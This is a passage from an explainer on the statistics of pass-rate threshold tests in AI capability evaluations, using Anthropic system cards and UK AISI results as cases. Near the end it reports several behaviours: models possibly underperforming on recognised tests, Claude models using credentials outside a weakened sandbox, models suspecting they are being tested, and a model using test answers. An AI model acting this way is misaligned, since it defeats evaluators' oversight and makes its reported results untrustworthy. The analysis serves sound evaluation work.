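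Here is the chance of 15 or more passes in 20 attempts when the average pass rate is 50%.

| Pass rates on the 20 tasks | Probability of 15 or more passes |
|---|---|
| all 50% | 2.07% |
| ten at 30%, ten at 70% | 1.29% |
| ten at 10%, ten at 90% | 0.06% |
| ten at 0%, ten at 100% | 0% |

The average count is 10 and the cutoff is 15, so the theorem applies and 2.07% is still the worst case. For the zero-pass test, if 299 different tasks have an average pass rate of 1%, the chance that none produces a pass is still at most 5%.

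The condition about distance from the average can fail at very low thresholds. With 51 attempts and a threshold of 0.1%, one pass is enough to reject, and the binomial formula gives a type I error probability of 4.97%. If one task has a pass rate of 5.1% and the other 50 have a rate of zero, the average is still 0.1% but the error probability is 5.1%, an excess too small to worry about.

Unequal rates matter more for power, and can raise or lower it. With a true average of 70%, the average count in 20 attempts is 14, which is below the cutoff of 15. Unequal rates make the count vary less around that average, so it reaches the cutoff less often. If the system always passes 14 of the tasks and always fails the other six, the test never rejects. With a true average of 80%, the average count is 16, and unequal rates can only raise the power above the 80.4% given by the binomial model. A test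 with good power under the binomial model therefore keeps it, but a weak test may become weaker.

Running each task several times helps here. With five runs per task, the system that always passes 14 of 20 tasks gets 70 passes in 100 attempts, well above the critical value of 59. Hoeffding's theorem also covers these 100 attempts, because with the tasks fixed they are still independent, with unequal pass rates. An evaluator who cares only about these tasks can therefore pool all the runs and use the ordinary exact test.

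### Running sampled tasks repeatedly

Pooling runs is unsafe if the tasks are a sample and the question is about the population they came from. Ten runs of an unusually easy task are evidence that it is easy, but they are little evidence about the other tasks in that population.

Let m be the number of tasks, R the number of runs per task and p the average pass rate over the population. The variance of a single attempt on a randomly chosen task is p(1 − p). Part of this comes from differences between the tasks' pass rates, and the rest from chance on a given task. The within-task correlation, ρ, is the share that comes from differences between tasks. The variance of the observed rate is then

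[p(1 − p)/(mR)] · [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the binomial variance for mR attempts. The second is the design effect, the factor by which repeated runs inflate that variance. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. If ten tasks have ten runs each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 attempts are about as informative as 18 independent ones.

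An evaluator who ignores this dependence will reject a true null hypothesis far too often. For 100 independent attempts and a threshold of 50%, the critical value of 59 passes has a type I error probability of 4.4%. With ten runs on each of ten tasks and ρ = 0.5, that probability is about 23% by a normal approximation. If every task either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1, and six tasks that always pass are enough to reach 59 passes. If half the tasks in the population always pass, a sample of ten includes at least six of them 37.7% of the time.

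More runs can't make up for having too few tasks, because the effective sample size never exceeds m/ρ. Detecting a true rate of 70% against a threshold of 50% took 37 independent attempts. With ρ = 0.5, these designs give an equivalent amount of information:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 |
| 5 | 23 | 115 |
| 10 | 21 | 210 |
| unlimited | 19 | unlimited |

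Doubling the runs from five to ten saves two tasks and costs 95 attempts.

### How strong is the correlation in practice?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it by giving 16 language models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. LeetCode's judge marked all 15,840 programs.

On average, 80% of the problems had either five passes or five failures in five runs. The median within-task correlation was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4. One model's 495 runs with one prompt therefore gave about as much information as 125 independent attempts, not much more than running the 99 problems once.

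Zhou and colleagues then compared the interval that treats the 495 runs as independent with more suitable intervals. This pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05, and too wide for the 99 problems themselves by a factor of 1.96. Both errors follow from ρ. The interval for new problems should be √(1 + 4ρ) = 1.99 times as wide as the pooled one, and the interval for the fixed problems should be √(1 − ρ) = 0.51 times as wide. The two errors happen to be similar in size in this design. With ten runs per problem instead of five, the pooled interval would be about 2.8 times too narrow for new problems.

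Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, compared with a single run, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Repetition can still be worthwhile if new problems are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues work out that the best number of runs is

√[ (1 − ρ)/ρ · (cost of a problem)/(cost of a run) ].

On their data, five runs are the best choice if a problem costs 73 to 88 times as much as a run, depending on how one averages over models.

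These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would lower ρ and make repetition more useful. The problems were the latest ones on the site, not a random sample, so the interval for "new problems" is an idealisation, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Because ρ depends on the setup, it is worth measuring in a pilot with two or three runs per task. A single run per task gives no information about it.

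### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

Pooling gives a valid test for fixed tasks, but the test has less power than it could when ρ is high. Estimating each task's variance from its repeated runs, and ignoring the differences between tasks, can improve the power, but with few runs the estimated variance can be zero, as it can for the Wald interval. This happens when every task gives the same result on all of its runs, even though some tasks may have a pass rate of 95% rather than 100%.

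Ye constructs intervals that avoid this problem and have guaranteed coverage for any number of tasks and runs and any set of pass rates. The method tests every possible distribution of pass rates across the tasks. It rejects a distribution if the observed share of tasks with at least k passes differs from the share expected under that distribution by more than the distribution's own implied variation allows. The interval contains the values given by the distributions that are not rejected. A threshold test is turned into a confidence bound in the same way, except that here each test is of a whole distribution.

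In exchange for the guarantee, Ye's intervals were wider than those of an existing, approximately valid method on real data with up to 128 runs per problem. They were about twice as wide for the broader population, which makes them a poor choice there. The more common shortcut of resampling the observed task scores and ignoring their noise is worse, because it gave too little coverage in 41 of Ye's 135 simulated settings.

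Some questions about fixed tasks can't be answered well with any realistic number of runs, such as what share of the tasks the system could ever pass. A task that the system fails in all 100 runs may still have a pass rate of 0.1%, so the data give a useful lower bound on this share but almost no upper bound.

### Remedies for sampled tasks

When the target is the pass rate across a wider population of tasks and new tasks are easy to obtain, the simplest remedy is to run each task once. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool, the exact binomial test keeps its guaranteed significance level at any sample size. This doesn't help if the tasks come in families, such as five questions about the same passage or 30 variations on one template. The evaluator has then sampled families, and results within a family are correlated just as repeated runs of one task are.

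When repeated or related attempts are unavoidable, an evaluator can use clustered standard errors. For each task, add up the deviations of its results from the overall average, and square the sum. Then add up these squares over the tasks, take the square root and divide by the total number of attempts. (The formula that Bowyer and colleagues give differs from this only by a negligible correction.)

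Suppose ten tasks with ten runs each give 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 passes. The total of 62 in 100 is enough to reject a threshold of 50% if the attempts are independent. The ordinary standard error is 4.9 points. To calculate the clustered standard error, the evaluator squares each task's difference from the average of 6.2 passes. The squares add up to 131.6, so the clustered standard error is √131.6/100, or 11.5 points. The observed rate is about one clustered standard error above the threshold, so the evaluator cannot reject the threshold.

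Clustered standard errors rely on a normal approximation whose accuracy depends on the number of clusters, not the number of attempts. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with related questions and found that, in small samples, both ordinary and clustered confidence intervals contained the true value less often than stated. A textbook correction is to treat the ten task averages as ten observations and use the t distribution, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.833. This helps, but it assumes that the task averages are roughly normally distributed, which they are not if most tasks always pass or always fail.

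A hierarchical model instead estimates the overall pass rate together with how much pass rates vary across tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version for small benchmarks with related questions. NIST favours generalized linear mixed models, which give each question a difficulty and each system an ability. In its analysis of 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also use them to separate the two sources of variance. For example, the language models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently.

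These models gain precision by making more assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these, but ten tasks are too few to show the shape of the distribution of pass rates. The Bayesian version also needs prior distributions, and Bowyer and colleagues judge it by its average coverage. As with Wilson's interval, good average coverage doesn't cap the type I error at a particular threshold. For a single high-stakes verdict, one run on each of many independent tasks is easier to defend than any of these models.

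None of this helps if something links the attempts across tasks. If an agent keeps notes between attempts, or a provider changes the model halfway through, the results on all tasks shift together. Zhou and colleagues name caching and drift in the provider's service as possible causes of such links, but they couldn't check for most of these effects because they didn't know the order in which the provider processed their requests.

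### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader can be wrong even if the attempts are independent. Zhou and colleagues point out that LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive, so a faulty program can pass. The problem is more serious when another language model grades free text. Many evaluators now use model graders because human graders are slow and expensive.

Consider an evaluator who wants to show that a system's failure rate is below a threshold t. Let TPR be the probability that the grader flags an output that is a true failure, and FPR the probability that it flags a good one. If the true failure rate is r, the grader flags a share

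TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · r

of all outputs. A system exactly at the threshold therefore appears to fail at a rate of

t′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · t.

If a grader flags 60% of real failures (TPR = 0.6) and 1% of acceptable outputs (FPR = 0.01), a system that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 3.95% of the time, so 3.95% is the correct threshold for the graded results. A system that really fails 6.5% of the time appears to fail 4.8% of the time. If the evaluator still compares this rate with 5%, the below-threshold test at the 5% level wrongly clears the system about 18% of the time with 10,000 graded outputs and about 78% of the time with 100,000. Grading more outputs makes this error more likely because it reduces random variation but doesn't correct the grader's mistakes.

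The grader in this example agrees with the truth on 96.5% of the outputs. Its Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.67, which researchers usually call "substantial agreement". But when failures are rare, a grader can miss many of them and still be right about nearly every output.

Arawjo warns against relying on such agreement figures. In his simulations, tests run directly on a language model's scores rejected true null hypotheses too often. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk also remained for pass-fail scores when agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa.

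A grader can also block safe systems by marking good outputs as failures. If it does this to 5% of good outputs, a perfect system appears to fail 5% of the time, so no amount of data would get it past an uncorrected threshold of 5%.

### Correcting for the grader

If the evaluator knows TPR and FPR, the remedy is to test the share of flagged outputs against t′ instead of t. Usually they have to estimate both from a sample that people have labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for the uncertainty in these estimates. The grader labels a large set of n outputs. People label a smaller set, in which they find n₁ failures and n₀ good outputs, and the grader labels these too. At the 5% level, the evaluator clears the system if the share of flagged outputs in the large set is below

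t′ − 1.645 · √[ t′(1 − t′)/n + t² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − t)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ],

with the estimated rates in place of the true ones. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling variance, and the other two come from estimating TPR and FPR.

Suppose people label 515 outputs and find 15 failures. The grader flags nine of the 15 failures and five of the 500 good outputs, so its estimated rates of flagging bad and good outputs are again 0.6 and 0.01. The grader then labels 10,000 further outputs. If the evaluator knew these rates for certain, the cutoff would be 3.63% flagged outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 4.5%. Because the rates are estimates, the cutoff drops to 2.66%, or a true failure rate of 2.8%. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". Having the grader label more outputs hardly narrows the gap. Even with an unlimited number, the cutoff corresponds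 to a true failure rate of 2.9%, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 515 human-labelled outputs, and most of it from the 15 failures.

The evaluator could also ignore the grader and test the human labels alone. The exact test against 5% clears the system if there are at most 17 failures in 515 outputs, and people found 15, so the system passes. But if the grader flags 270 of the 10,000 outputs, or 2.70%, the corrected test does not clear the system, even though it uses 10,000 more labels.

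This can happen because the test uses the human labels only to learn about the grader. It ignores the most direct evidence they contain, which is the share of failures among them. Feng and colleagues prove that, for large samples, their test has more power than the human labels alone if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ t² · TPR(1 − TPR)/r + (1 − t)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − r) ] / [ r(1 − r) ].

For a threshold of 5% and a true failure rate of 3%, a grader with TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.01 satisfies this condition, but raising the FPR to 0.02 violates it. When failures are rare, even a low false-positive rate accounts for many of the flags, so the method helps only if the grader is very accurate.

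Feng and colleagues tried their test on simulated data and three public datasets. Two datasets contain toxic comments and hate speech, which small language models classified and a larger one graded. The third, SafeRLHF, covers the safety of a chat model's answers. The type I error probability stayed close to the intended 5%, and the test did better than one using only human labels when the grader was good.

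### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of evidence. It starts from the failure rate that people found and adjusts it with the grader's labels:

estimate = h + λ · (g − g_h).

Here h is the share of failures in the human-labelled sample, g is the share of outputs the grader flags in the large set, and g_h is the share it flags in the human-labelled sample. If the grader flags a larger share of outputs in the large set than in the human-labelled sample, the human-labelled sample probably contained fewer failures than usual by chance, so the estimate goes up. A biased grader does not shift the estimate on average, because the bias affects g and g_h equally and cancels.

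The original method sets the weight λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the variance, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6 and the estimate is 2.9%, below the cutoff of about 4.0%, so the system is cleared. With the grader, the 515 human labels are as informative as about 800 would be without it.

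In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor graders. They defend their test because it shows evaluators how the grader's errors affect the verdict, which helps them choose a grader. That is a good reason to estimate TPR and FPR. But evaluators can calculate both rates from the same labels and still base the verdict on prediction-powered inference, so it isn't a good reason to use the less powerful test.

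Arawjo also recommends prediction-powered inference, but only with a reasonable grader. His rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores should be at least 0.4, and that a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. On the 515 human-labelled outputs, the example's grader has a squared correlation of only about 0.37, although its Cohen's kappa is 0.61. His software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

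### Does the correction cap the error?

Feng and colleagues prove that their test's type I error probability is at most the significance level plus a remainder that shrinks with the square roots of the sample sizes. This is weaker than the finite-sample control of the type I error that they say the test guarantees, and they don't calculate how large the remainder is. The remainder comes from a normal approximation. They acknowledge this among the paper's limitations and warn there about very small human-labelled sets and rare failures.

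Many safety thresholds concern rare failures. Suppose people label 100 outputs, five of which are failures, and the grader labels 10,000 others. The grader's true TPR is 0.6 and the true failure rate is exactly 5%. The grader flags all five human-labelled failures with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. When that happens, the estimated TPR is 100%, its variance term is zero, and the test almost always clears the system. This alone raises the type I error probability above 5%.

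PPI++ has a similar weakness in the simple form that Feng and colleagues describe. If the human-labelled sample contains no failures, the weight, the estimate and its standard error are all zero, so the evaluator clears the system regardless of what the grader flagged. With 15 human labels and a true failure rate of 5%, the sample contains no failures 46% of the time. Arawjo's version adjusts the weight for small samples, but a minimum number of labels does not ensure that any of them are failures.

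An evaluator who needs a guaranteed cap on the error rate can build a test from exact bounds, as Feng and colleagues suggest for future work. One way is to divide the 5% error allowance equally among three steps. The first two are lower confidence bounds on TPR and FPR, which together give the lowest plausible value of t′, and the third is an exact binomial test against that value. The Bonferroni argument then limits the total error to at most 5%. In the example with 515 human labels, the system passes this test only if the grader flags at most about 1.5% of the outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 0.9%. The exact test on the human labels alone has the same 5% cap and far more power, so it is the better choice when there are few human-labelled failures.

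All these corrections assume that the human labels are right and that the human-labelled outputs come from the same source as the rest. A grader's error rates on one system's outputs may not hold for another system, whose failures may be harder to spot. Feng and colleagues add that evaluators must not use the test's human labels to pick the best of several graders, for the same reason that they must not pick the best prompt. A grader that misjudges one answer to a task will probably misjudge similar answers in the same way. Ten runs of that task then repeat the grader's mistake as well as the system's behaviour, so the human labels, too, should cover many different tasks.

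## How do AI developers and evaluators use pass-rate thresholds?

With each major release of its Claude models, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and risks. Several of these cards state pass-rate thresholds in enough detail to compare them with the tests described so far.

### Half of the hard coding problems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 uses problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. Anthropic selected the 42 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold is a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 problems and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, so both were below the threshold.

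The rule helps Anthropic decide whether a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A score below the threshold counts as evidence that the model can't. The claim to be proved is therefore that the true pass rate is below 50%, and the null hypothesis is that it is at least 50%.

The rule specifies no significance level or power and compares the average score directly with 50%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score below the threshold about half the time, so the type I error probability is about 50%.

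Anthropic kept the rule for later models but added three problems. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an average of 20.4 out of 45, though the wording of the rule still has "42 problems". Anthropic reports 21 for Claude Opus 4.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports 21.7, just under the limit of 22.5.

The next table shows p-values, calculated from the published scores, for the null hypothesis that the true rate is at least 50%. The cards do not include these p-values.

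| Model | Average solved | Pass rate | p-value for these problems | Rough p-value for problems like them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 0.24 | 0.39 |

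The first column of p-values pools all 420 or 450 attempts, which is safe if only these problems matter. The second column treats the problems as a sample from a wider set. It assumes a within-task correlation of 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues found on LeetCode, so 450 attempts count as about 58 independent ones. The correlation on Anthropic's problems may well differ.

Anthropic wants to know about software tasks in general, so the last column is closer to its question. In that column, only Sonnet 4 scored low enough to reject a rate of 50% at the 5% level. To reject that rate, a model would have to solve 17 or fewer of the 45 problems on average. A model with a true rate of 40% would score that low less than half the time, so a rule with a 5% cap would also need many more problems.

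Anthropic's rule is defensible if the real danger begins well above the threshold. A model that scores slightly below the threshold is then still far from dangerous, and wrongly concluding that a model is below it does little harm. In that case, a cautious threshold can serve the purpose of a significance level. But this defence requires an argument about how far the threshold is from the danger, and it gets weaker as scores approach the threshold.

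Anthropic reports uncertainty for other results in the same cards. Opus 4, for example, gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, with a margin of 0.30 points. Anthropic calls Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on this measure statistically significant. The same card lists a refusal rate for harmless requests as 0.00%, plus or minus 0.00%, which looks like the zero-width interval that the Wald method produces when a sample contains no refusals. So the threshold decisions have less statistical support than some of the routine comparisons.

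### One pass in five

The card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a second test of the same software skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, created a task in which a model must write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. A trial passes if the program reaches an accuracy score (F1) of at least 80%. Anthropic set the threshold at a pass rate of 20%.

Opus 4 passed 15 of 46 trials (32.6%), and Sonnet 4 passed 8 of 29 (27.6%). Anthropic treats both as above the threshold. An above-threshold test at the 5% level would support this conclusion for Opus 4 (p = 0.03) but not for Sonnet 4 (p = 0.21).

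Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 4 is still right for its purpose. Because the test is meant to rule out a capability, the verdict doesn't require evidence that the model's pass rate exceeds 20%, only a lack of significant evidence that the rate is below 20%. At the 5% level, a result would be significant evidence of a lower rate if the model passed at most one of 29 trials, or at most four of 46.

The rule as written is much more lenient, because it would rule out the capability after as many as five passes in 29 trials or nine in 46. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would get such a result 46% of the time with 29 trials and 56% with 46. A model near the threshold can therefore be cleared by luck, although neither of these two was.

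Anthropic then called the evaluation saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the capability. By Sonnet 4.5, it had dropped the task from its list, leaving the hard coding problems as the only listed test of these skills. If a developer claims that a capability is absent only when every test shows its absence, removing a test that doesn't show this makes the claim easier to support. The removal mattered little here because Anthropic said in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its models had arguably reached this level and that it had already put the corresponding security standard in place.

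### When the scores reach the threshold

Anthropic also had tests for a higher level, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. One was a suite of research tasks with a weighted average score. Anthropic intended a score below 0.6 to rule out the capability, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

Opus 4.5 crossed the threshold by 0.004, a margin that is hard to interpret without a measure of uncertainty. Sonnet 4's reported score on this suite rose from 0.365 in the May 2025 card to 0.403 in the September card, a change more than nine times as large as that margin. Better prompts or chance might explain the change.

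The result of a study of virology experts was just as close to its threshold, but below it. Anthropic had announced in advance that an uplift of more than 2 would be an important warning sign, and participants who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on average as those with only the internet. The uplift would have reached 2 if the Opus 4.5 group had averaged 0.678 instead of 0.668, and one participant with a different background might have made that difference.

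Other rules depend on which runs count. In a task that asks a model to improve a weaker model's performance, Opus 4.5's best score was above the threshold of 0.9 but its mean was below. Using the best score is cautious about danger, but more runs then make crossing the threshold more likely even if the model hasn't changed. The rule should therefore fix the number of runs as well as the statistic. It should also specify how to combine results across tasks. Sonnet 4.6 crossed the lower of two thresholds on three of six computational biology tasks, but Anthropic described it as not crossing the threshold on that evaluation.

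For Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped relying on the automated research tests alone. It argues that these tests cover short tasks, while a researcher's job involves long projects and collaboration. It also asked 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, and none thought the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher.

The survey also has a threshold, and counts as ruling out the capability if fewer than half of the participants believe the model can do the job and their median estimate of the productivity boost is below a factor of three. For Opus 4, Anthropic had asked only four people. If half of all its researchers had believed the model could fully automate the job, there would have been a 6.25% chance that four picked at random all said no, so even a unanimous no could not have met a 5% significance level. Eighteen answers are better evidence, provided the employees judge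 the question well and don't influence one another.

By February 2026, Sonnet 4.6 had crossed most of the thresholds for automated research. Anthropic still did not believe the model met the full definition, but wrote that it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". Anthropic had already put the higher level's safeguards in place, which is a sensible response to an inconclusive result because it doesn't depend on the test settling the matter.

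Anthropic also changed its general approach that month. The new version of its safety policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

The newer cards still contain numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development attributable to AI. For biological and chemical weapons, the card relies on the model's weaknesses, several of which Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Readers can examine these reasons but can't calculate how often such judgements would miss a dangerous model.

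The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. He agrees with the decision on biological weapons but asks what higher number would have changed it. He disagrees with the decision on AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model that he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2.

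An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 doesn't show whether the factor is above or below 2. So the dispute depends on who has to prove their claim, as it does when a pass-rate test is inconclusive. Replacing a pass-rate threshold with a broader measure may make the evidence more relevant, but someone still has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Ten attacks on a network

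The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published results from simulated attacks on computer networks in 2026. The AI system completed the attack in three of ten runs in one set and six of ten in another.

After three completions in ten attempts, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is 8.7% and the upper bound is 60.7%. After six, the lower bound is 30% and the upper bound is 85%. Neither result shows whether the true rate is above or below 50%.

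With ten runs, a test at the 5% level shows that the true rate is above 50% only if the system completes at least nine attacks, and below 50% only if it completes at most one. A system with a true rate of 70% would complete nine or more only 15% of the time. The two results also don't differ significantly from each other. If the true rate were the same in both sets and the system completed nine attacks in total, a split at least this favourable to the second set would occur about 18% of the time.

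But 50%, which the Institute did not set, may be the wrong threshold for an attack, because someone who can keep trying doesn't need to succeed half the time. Three completions in ten are enough to reject a rate of 5%, with a p-value of 0.01. Even at the lower bound of 8.7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Ten runs can therefore be enough to show that a system is dangerous, even though they are far too few to show that it usually succeeds.

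Ten runs are too few to show that a system is safe when the threshold is low, because a system with a true pass rate of 10% fails all ten 35% of the time.

### Claims that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi address this problem in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. According to the abstract, they treat the claim that a capability is absent as a test of whether the pass rate is below a safety threshold, and derive exact tests and power curves for it.

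The saving of up to 40% that they report for sequential testing is an average for cases where the capability is absent. This is plausible, since Wald's test in the earlier example took about 23 attempts instead of 37 when the null hypothesis was false, a saving of 38%. The saving will differ for other thresholds and error limits.

Evaluators who test several capabilities can use the Bonferroni correction or a less strict one from Simes. For m tests, Simes's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with 2α/m, and so on up to α. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that all m null hypotheses are true. For example, with two tests, α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the Bonferroni correction doesn't reject this hypothesis because neither p-value is at or below 0.025, but Simes's method does because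 the larger one is below 0.05. The evaluator can then conclude only that at least one of the two capabilities is below its threshold, and the method relies on assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. A developer who wants to say that both are below needs the intersection-union test instead.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. The abstract doesn't name the evaluations or give the thresholds. The threshold matters a lot because an evaluation with 50 attempts has reasonable power to show that a rate is below 50%, but none to show that it is below 1%. Evaluators who never stated a threshold could object to one that someone else infers from their claims, and stating one is the best way to prevent this.

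### What more attempts cannot fix

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a system passes 30% of attempts with the evaluator's prompts and tools but would pass 60% with better ones. A test at the 5% significance level of whether the pass rate is below the threshold clears the system 81% of the time with 37 attempts and 99% of the time with 100. That result is correct for the evaluator's prompts and tools. But if the decision maker cares about what a skilled user could achieve, clearing the system is the wrong decision, and running more attempts makes it more likely.

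Elicitation, evaluators' term for getting a model to perform at its best, can make a large difference to scores. On Anthropic's research suite in May 2025, Opus 4 (0.355) and Sonnet 4 (0.365) scored below the older Sonnet 3.7 (0.440). Anthropic suggested that this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. Tools matter too. Most participants in the Opus 4.5 survey said they would rather lose the new model than the coding tool they used it with.

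An evaluator can allow for weak elicitation by testing against a lower threshold. If the threshold is 50% and better prompts could plausibly add ten points, the evaluator should show that the measured rate is below 40%. For a system with a measured rate of 30%, this raises the number of attempts needed for 80% power from 37 to about 142. Justifying the ten points is the difficult part, and it takes experiments with other prompts and tools rather than more runs with the same ones.

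A model might also fail on purpose. If it would pass 60% of attempts but recognises half of them as tests and fails those, its measured rate is 30%, and the evaluator again clears it. Collecting more data does not prevent this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for its predecessor.

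With so many scenarios, luck can hardly explain the difference. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice the suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Their suspicion doesn't prove that they behaved better because of it. Evaluators need other evidence to find out, and Anthropic uses transcripts from internal use, monitoring during training, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

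The measured rate can also be too high. Sonnet 4.6 seemed to cross a threshold for forecasting in two trials, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers. Counting such trials as passes would have been wrong even with many more trials.

Finally, developers need to know how the threshold relates to harm. On a set of questions about unusual biology problems, Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic says it is unclear which score should cause concern, because it doesn't know how a score relates to the ability to develop weapons. It therefore doesn't treat the test as strong evidence that a model is safe. A much larger set of questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't show how it relates to that ability.

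A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and an inability safety case argues that the system is not capable of causing the harm in question. In the UK AI Security Institute's template for an inability case about cyberattacks, the developer first identifies how a model could cause serious harm, then derives tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, decides how to test the model on them, and only then turns to the results.

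A threshold test belongs to the last step of the template. If an attacker could cause the harm without being able to do the chosen task, a low pass rate on that task is little evidence that the model is safe. If the test gives the model worse tools than an attacker would have, it measures a weaker system than the attacker would use. The template is useful because a critic can identify the step that fails. It doesn't set the amount of error allowed in the final test, so the developer still has to choose a significance level and a power.

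### What official guidance asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations and for elicitation that matches what people who misuse a model could realistically do. It does not set a number of runs, a significance level or a minimum power.

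NIST's 2026 report on evaluation statistics is more specific about method. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, but it doesn't set a required sample size or error level either.

There are good reasons not to require the same sample size and significance level for every evaluation. A test that costs a few cents per attempt can use a much larger sample than a trial with expert virologists, and the right significance level depends on how bad each mistake would be. But regulators could require developers to state their choices before testing. For the hard coding problems, developers would state the claim to be proved, whether it covers only these 45 problems or others like them, the highest acceptable chance of a false clearance, and the chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. This would require no new mathematics or extra runs, and readers could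 then see whether a score of 21.7 against a limit of 22.5 could ever have settled whether the model was below the limit.

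## What does the result say about the system that was tested?

Suppose a system passes 15 of 20 attempts, so a test at the 5% significance level rejects the hypothesis that its true pass rate is at most 50%. The significance level limits how often the test rejects this hypothesis when it is true. The reader wants to know how likely the hypothesis is to be true once the test has rejected it, and that probability can be higher than 5%.

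### What the guarantee covers

If an evaluator runs many tests at the 5% level, then on average at most 5% of those with a true null hypothesis will end in rejection. This holds even if the tests differ in system, threshold and number of attempts, as long as each has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

As Neyman and Pearson acknowledged in 1933, this guarantee leaves open whether any one of the tested hypotheses is true.

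In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), Neyman uses coin tosses to explain why a probability stated before an experiment does not apply to its particular result. A fair coin tossed twice has a probability of 1/2 of giving exactly one head. If both tosses come up heads and we substitute 2 for the number of heads, we get "the probability that 2 equals 1 is 1/2", which is nonsense. Similarly, before the attempts, a 95% lower bound has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the true rate. After 15 passes in 20, the bound is 54.4%, and the true rate is either at least 54.4% or below it.

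### How many rejections are correct?

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 systems, of which 100 exceed the threshold. With a power of 80%, the test detects 80 of them. With a type I error probability of 5%, it also rejects the null hypothesis for 45 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 125 rejections, or 64%, are correct.

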